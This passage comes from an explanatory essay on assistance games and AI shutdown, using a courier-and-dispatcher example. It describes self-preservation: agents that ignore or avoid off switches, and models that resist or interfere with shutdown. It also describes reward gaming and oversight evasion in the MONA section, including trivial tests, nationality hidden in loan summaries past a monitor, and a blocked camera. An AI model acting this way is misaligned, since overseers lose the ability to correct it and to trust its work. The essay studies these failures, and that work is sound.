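leave the parcel: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−5) = 0.4

return to the depot: 0

ask the dispatcher: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4

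Asking is worth 2 points more than acting, because the dispatcher will stop the courier exactly when the plan is bad. A courier that switched off its radio would lose those 2 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the action might be good or bad.

The courier has an incentive to ask only if the dispatcher's answer depends on whether the plan is good. If a faulty radio cancelled half of all plans at random, waiting for an answer would be worth 0.2, and the courier should leave the parcel without asking. A courier that is sure the pharmacy is fine also has no incentive to ask, because it expects 4 points from acting and only 3.96 from asking a dispatcher who wrongly refuses 1% of the time.

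### Confident agents and fallible people

The table shows what happens as the courier becomes more confident. The last column gives the dispatcher's error rate above which asking is worse than acting, assuming the dispatcher is equally likely to misjudge good and bad plans.

| Chance the plan is good | Act | Ask a perfect dispatcher | Gain from asking | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
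| 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 2.00 | 45% |
| 0.95 | 3.55 | 3.80 | 0.25 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 3.91 | 3.96 | 0.05 | 1% |

At 60% confidence, the courier should defer to a dispatcher who is only slightly better than a coin toss. At 99%, it should stop asking if it has almost any doubt about the dispatcher, or if asking carries even a small penalty, such as 0.1 points for the dispatcher's time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar calculation to conversation. Its agent considers possible user intentions, written in ordinary language, and weighs the value of a question against the penalty for asking it.

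An agent can stop deferring and still be working correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent with a correct model does at least as well as one that always obeys, and better if the person makes mistakes. In their simulations, the agent obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are right.

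The danger is an agent that is confident and wrong, but Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that even an uncertain agent may not defer. If it expects to learn more, it can avoid being switched off, study people's behaviour, and then act on what it learns. For example, the courier could turn off its radio and read the dispatcher's old messages. If those messages reveal whether the dispatcher trusts the pharmacy, reading them is worth 2.4, the same as asking a dispatcher who never errs. Asking one who errs 10% of the time is worth only 1.96. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their game, in which the person's decision is the only source of information.

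If the agent always learned the right preferences in the end, its loss of deference would matter much less. Arbital accepts this but argues that nobody knows how to specify a learning process that would reliably find them. Designers of an agent that is uncertain about people's preferences therefore don't have to write down what people want, but they still have to specify how people's behaviour reveals it.

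### When the model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an error in the agent's specification can lead it to ignore an order to shut down. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for assistance games.) In Carey's example, there is a 10% chance that a programming mistake has reversed a sign in the agent's reward function. In half of those cases, the agent ignores the order and causes a loss of 50. The expected loss is therefore 2.5, but the most anyone can gain from the agent is 2, so its expected value is negative whatever the person does. The agent is uncertain about the person's preferences, but not about the part of its model that contains the mistake.

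A hard-coded rule to shut down on command raises the expected value to 0.9, because the person can get 1 point from a working agent and shut down a faulty one for 0 points. But the rule fails if the agent can avoid the place where the shutdown command works.

A more ordinary mistake is leaving a feature out of the model. Milli and colleagues found that an agent whose model lacks a feature the person cares about obeys less than it should, while irrelevant extra features make it obey more. If the courier's model doesn't include the temperature in the van, an order to avoid a sunny road looks to it like an error. To detect a missing feature, Milli and colleagues suggest checking whether the agent would follow a first order. An agent that uses one common method of estimating preferences should follow nearly any first order, so if it wouldn't, its model probably lacks a feature.

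Deference can also fail when the agent has information that the person lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent with code for deleting files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Old code | Modern code |
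|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the agent runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. So even with a perfectly rational user, the best agent sometimes bypasses the off switch. If the agent could tell the user which code it had, the user could approve only the two combinations that work, and the average would be 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that partial communication, or giving the user more information, can make the agent defer less.

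All these results assume that the agent maximises expected utility. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse even free information, because the information might be misleading. Such an agent might have no reason to ask the user, however uncertain it was.

### An assistant that infers the goal

Most early experiments on assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tested a game with more than 10^400. A person builds a house in the video game Minecraft from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Each correct change to a block earns both of them 1 point, and each incorrect change loses them 1.

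AssistanceZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, with a neural network that predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The search simulates the assistant's possible actions and the person's responses, and scores them by averaging over the possible blueprints. In simulations, the assistant built about 27% of the house. A carefully tuned version of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that doesn't plan, built at most 7%. Turning off the search after training made no difference, so planning seems to have helped mainly by producing a better policy during training.

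The assistants' performance also depended on the model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried simulated builders that took nearly optimal actions, but these predicted real people's actions poorly and produced the worst assistants. A better model combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 building sessions.

Sixteen people then each built a house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human assistant, and with an assistant trained to imitate people. They rated each assistant's helpfulness out of 5:

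| Assistant | Helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Trained by imitation | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Human expert | 4.0 |

People also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the rest.

This is good evidence that an agent can treat a correction as information about the goal and apply it more widely. But the study didn't test whether such an agent would accept being switched off, and it involved misplaced blocks, which are easy to fix. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained on human comparisons, partly because single actions, such as a step to the left, are hard to judge.

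*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning methods for a person and an assistant who play repeatedly. In the long run, the pair achieves at least about 63% of the value of the best joint strategy. Guaranteeing a higher percentage is computationally intractable, so even a cooperative pair with a correct reward function may fall well short of ideal assistance.

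### Uncertainty without a reward model

The argument for deference doesn't automatically apply to a policy trained directly on comparisons, which gives a probability for each action, not for each thing the user might want. If the courier's policy leaves parcels at the pharmacy 60% of the time, this may be because the dispatchers disagree about the pharmacy, or because they think the two options are almost equally good. Asking them would be useful in the first case and nearly useless in the second, but the policy's probabilities don't show which case applies.

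An ordinary reward model has a similar problem. It might give leaving the parcel a score of 0.4 without showing that this is an average of +4 and −5. A policy trained on that score learns to leave the parcel rather than ask. The relevant difference is therefore whether the agent represents its uncertainty and can act on it, not whether it has a reward model. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person sometimes makes mistakes, only an uncertain agent will leave its off switch working.

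Learning from human feedback doesn't guarantee deference. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which language models with more of this training expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. The models were answering questionnaires, so their answers may not reflect what they would do.

Designers could add uncertainty without a reward model. For example, they could train five policies on different samples of the comparisons and compare their implicit rewards. If three policies rate leaving the parcel 4 points above returning it and two rate it 5 points below, the courier can do the same calculation as in the off-switch game. However, all five could share a mistake, especially if none of the comparisons involved a pharmacy.

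Another option is to train deference directly, by having raters prefer runs in which the courier stops when told to. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Paul Christiano's argument that rewarding deference and penalising shutdown avoidance could make deference stable. The agent then doesn't need to calculate the value of asking, but its deference must carry over to situations that weren't in the training data.

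### Choosing what an overseer would approve

Christiano, who led the backflip experiments, has also proposed an agent whose deference doesn't depend on uncertainty about a goal. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, the agent, Arthur, estimates how his overseer, Hugh, would rate each action after long thought, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. If Hugh would give a low rating to disabling the off switch, Arthur leaves the switch alone, even if disabling it would help with everything else Hugh wants.

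Approval can come from a learned model of ratings, or it can train a policy directly through comparisons of individual actions. Either way, the overseer judges the action itself rather than the total reward that follows.

Christiano expects an agent that learns preferences to fail more gently than one with the wrong goal. If the overseer, Hugh, rates actions carelessly, the agent, Arthur, will act carelessly but will have no reason to hide this from Hugh. However, Arthur only takes actions that look good to both of them, so in chess it would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when better ones exist.

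The ratings also have to account for risk. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting 0.01, so Arthur crosses. An ordinal planner makes the same mistake when it counts wins and ignores their size. If Hugh instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for waiting and −100 for a collapse, crossing has an expected rating of −0.01 and Arthur waits. Hugh could also rate each action by what Arthur knew at the time.

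One of Christiano's main concerns is whether every part of an intelligent agent can work this way. Arthur may need to plan and gather information to predict Hugh's ratings, and the part of the system that does this might pursue its own goals.

### Approval without long-range optimisation

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turn a similar idea into a training method. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The two objectives are

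ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected future rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval now

The overseer can approve of an action because it looks useful later. But training never gives an action credit for what actually happens later.

Suppose the courier cheats by photographing the barcode in the morning and scanning the photograph in the afternoon. Ordinary reinforcement learning can use the afternoon's reward to reinforce taking the photograph. Under MONA, the courier learns to take the photograph only if the overseer sees a good reason for it in the morning.

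Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. It received a high reward, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA received less reward but wrote better code, although both methods used the same feedback.

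In the second, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the summary. The data was rigged so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and questioned those of an otherwise identical English applicant. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

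The third was a simple grid in which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera with one box so that they could get reward for pushing in both. The MONA agent pushed in only one.

The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used that copy's success as the approval score. The trained model again learned to hide information about nationality in its summaries. So although showing raters the consequences before they judge helped in the television-shopping experiment, it can also reward multi-step exploits.

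MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as flattering the user or writing code that contains the expected answers. It also rules out good plans that the overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems, which they think people can still monitor in other ways.

The MONA experiments also didn't test shutdown. But the paper's analysis shows that a MONA agent's objective gives it no incentive to control later rewards. Disabling an off switch usually increases only later rewards, so this suggests that MONA would remove the training incentive to disable the switch, provided the overseer doesn't approve of doing so.

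### The case for a narrow goal

Limiting how far an agent optimises may matter more than where its objective comes from. A designer could tell the courier to deliver one parcel by 5 p.m., using one van and at most 20 litres of fuel, and then stop. These restrictions limit the damage a mistake in the goal can do. An agent that maximises a learned function without limit can always gain by doing more, and reward hacking tends to get worse as it does more. Arbital notes that an agent whose preferences cover only its task may have less reason to conflict with people, because it doesn't care what happens to resources the task doesn't need.

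However, fetching coffee is also a narrow goal. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the dispatcher will radio the courier to turn back. The slow plan's chance of success is 0.99 with the radio off but only about 0.97 (0.99 × 0.98) with it on, so a planner that maximises the chance of delivery will turn the radio off.

The designer can also limit the optimisation by accepting any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. The courier then has no need to turn off the radio, but it still could, so the designer can add a separate rule forbidding it. Carey argues for this kind of safeguard because one small piece of code is easier to verify than an entire model of human values. Experience with language models suggests that the rule is necessary. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering*, some tool-using models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task.

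It is hard to make an agent both useful and indifferent to shutdown. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves that agents that meet some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, even when doing so sets back their other goals. Thornley has also proposed dropping the requirement that the agent's preferences be complete, so that it has no preference between runs of different lengths. The courier would still prefer a good five-hour trip to a bad one, but it would have no preference between a five-hour trip and one the dispatcher stops after two. It would then have no reason to use fuel to avoid a recall. This approach doesn't require uncertainty about the objective, so in principle it could work with either a written goal or learned preferences.

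Obeying every shutdown order can also do harm, since people give some orders by mistake. Milli and colleagues still recommend erring on the side of obedience while agents' models of people are unreliable. For the courier, an unnecessary recall usually means a late parcel, which is worth accepting to be able to stop a faulty van. For the car with the toddler, obeying a mistaken order could mean stopping in traffic. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) allows for such differences by specifying the circumstances in which an agent must not try to prevent shutdown requests. The courier's designers could require it to obey any recall from the dispatcher, but not one from a passer-by who has found the radio frequency.
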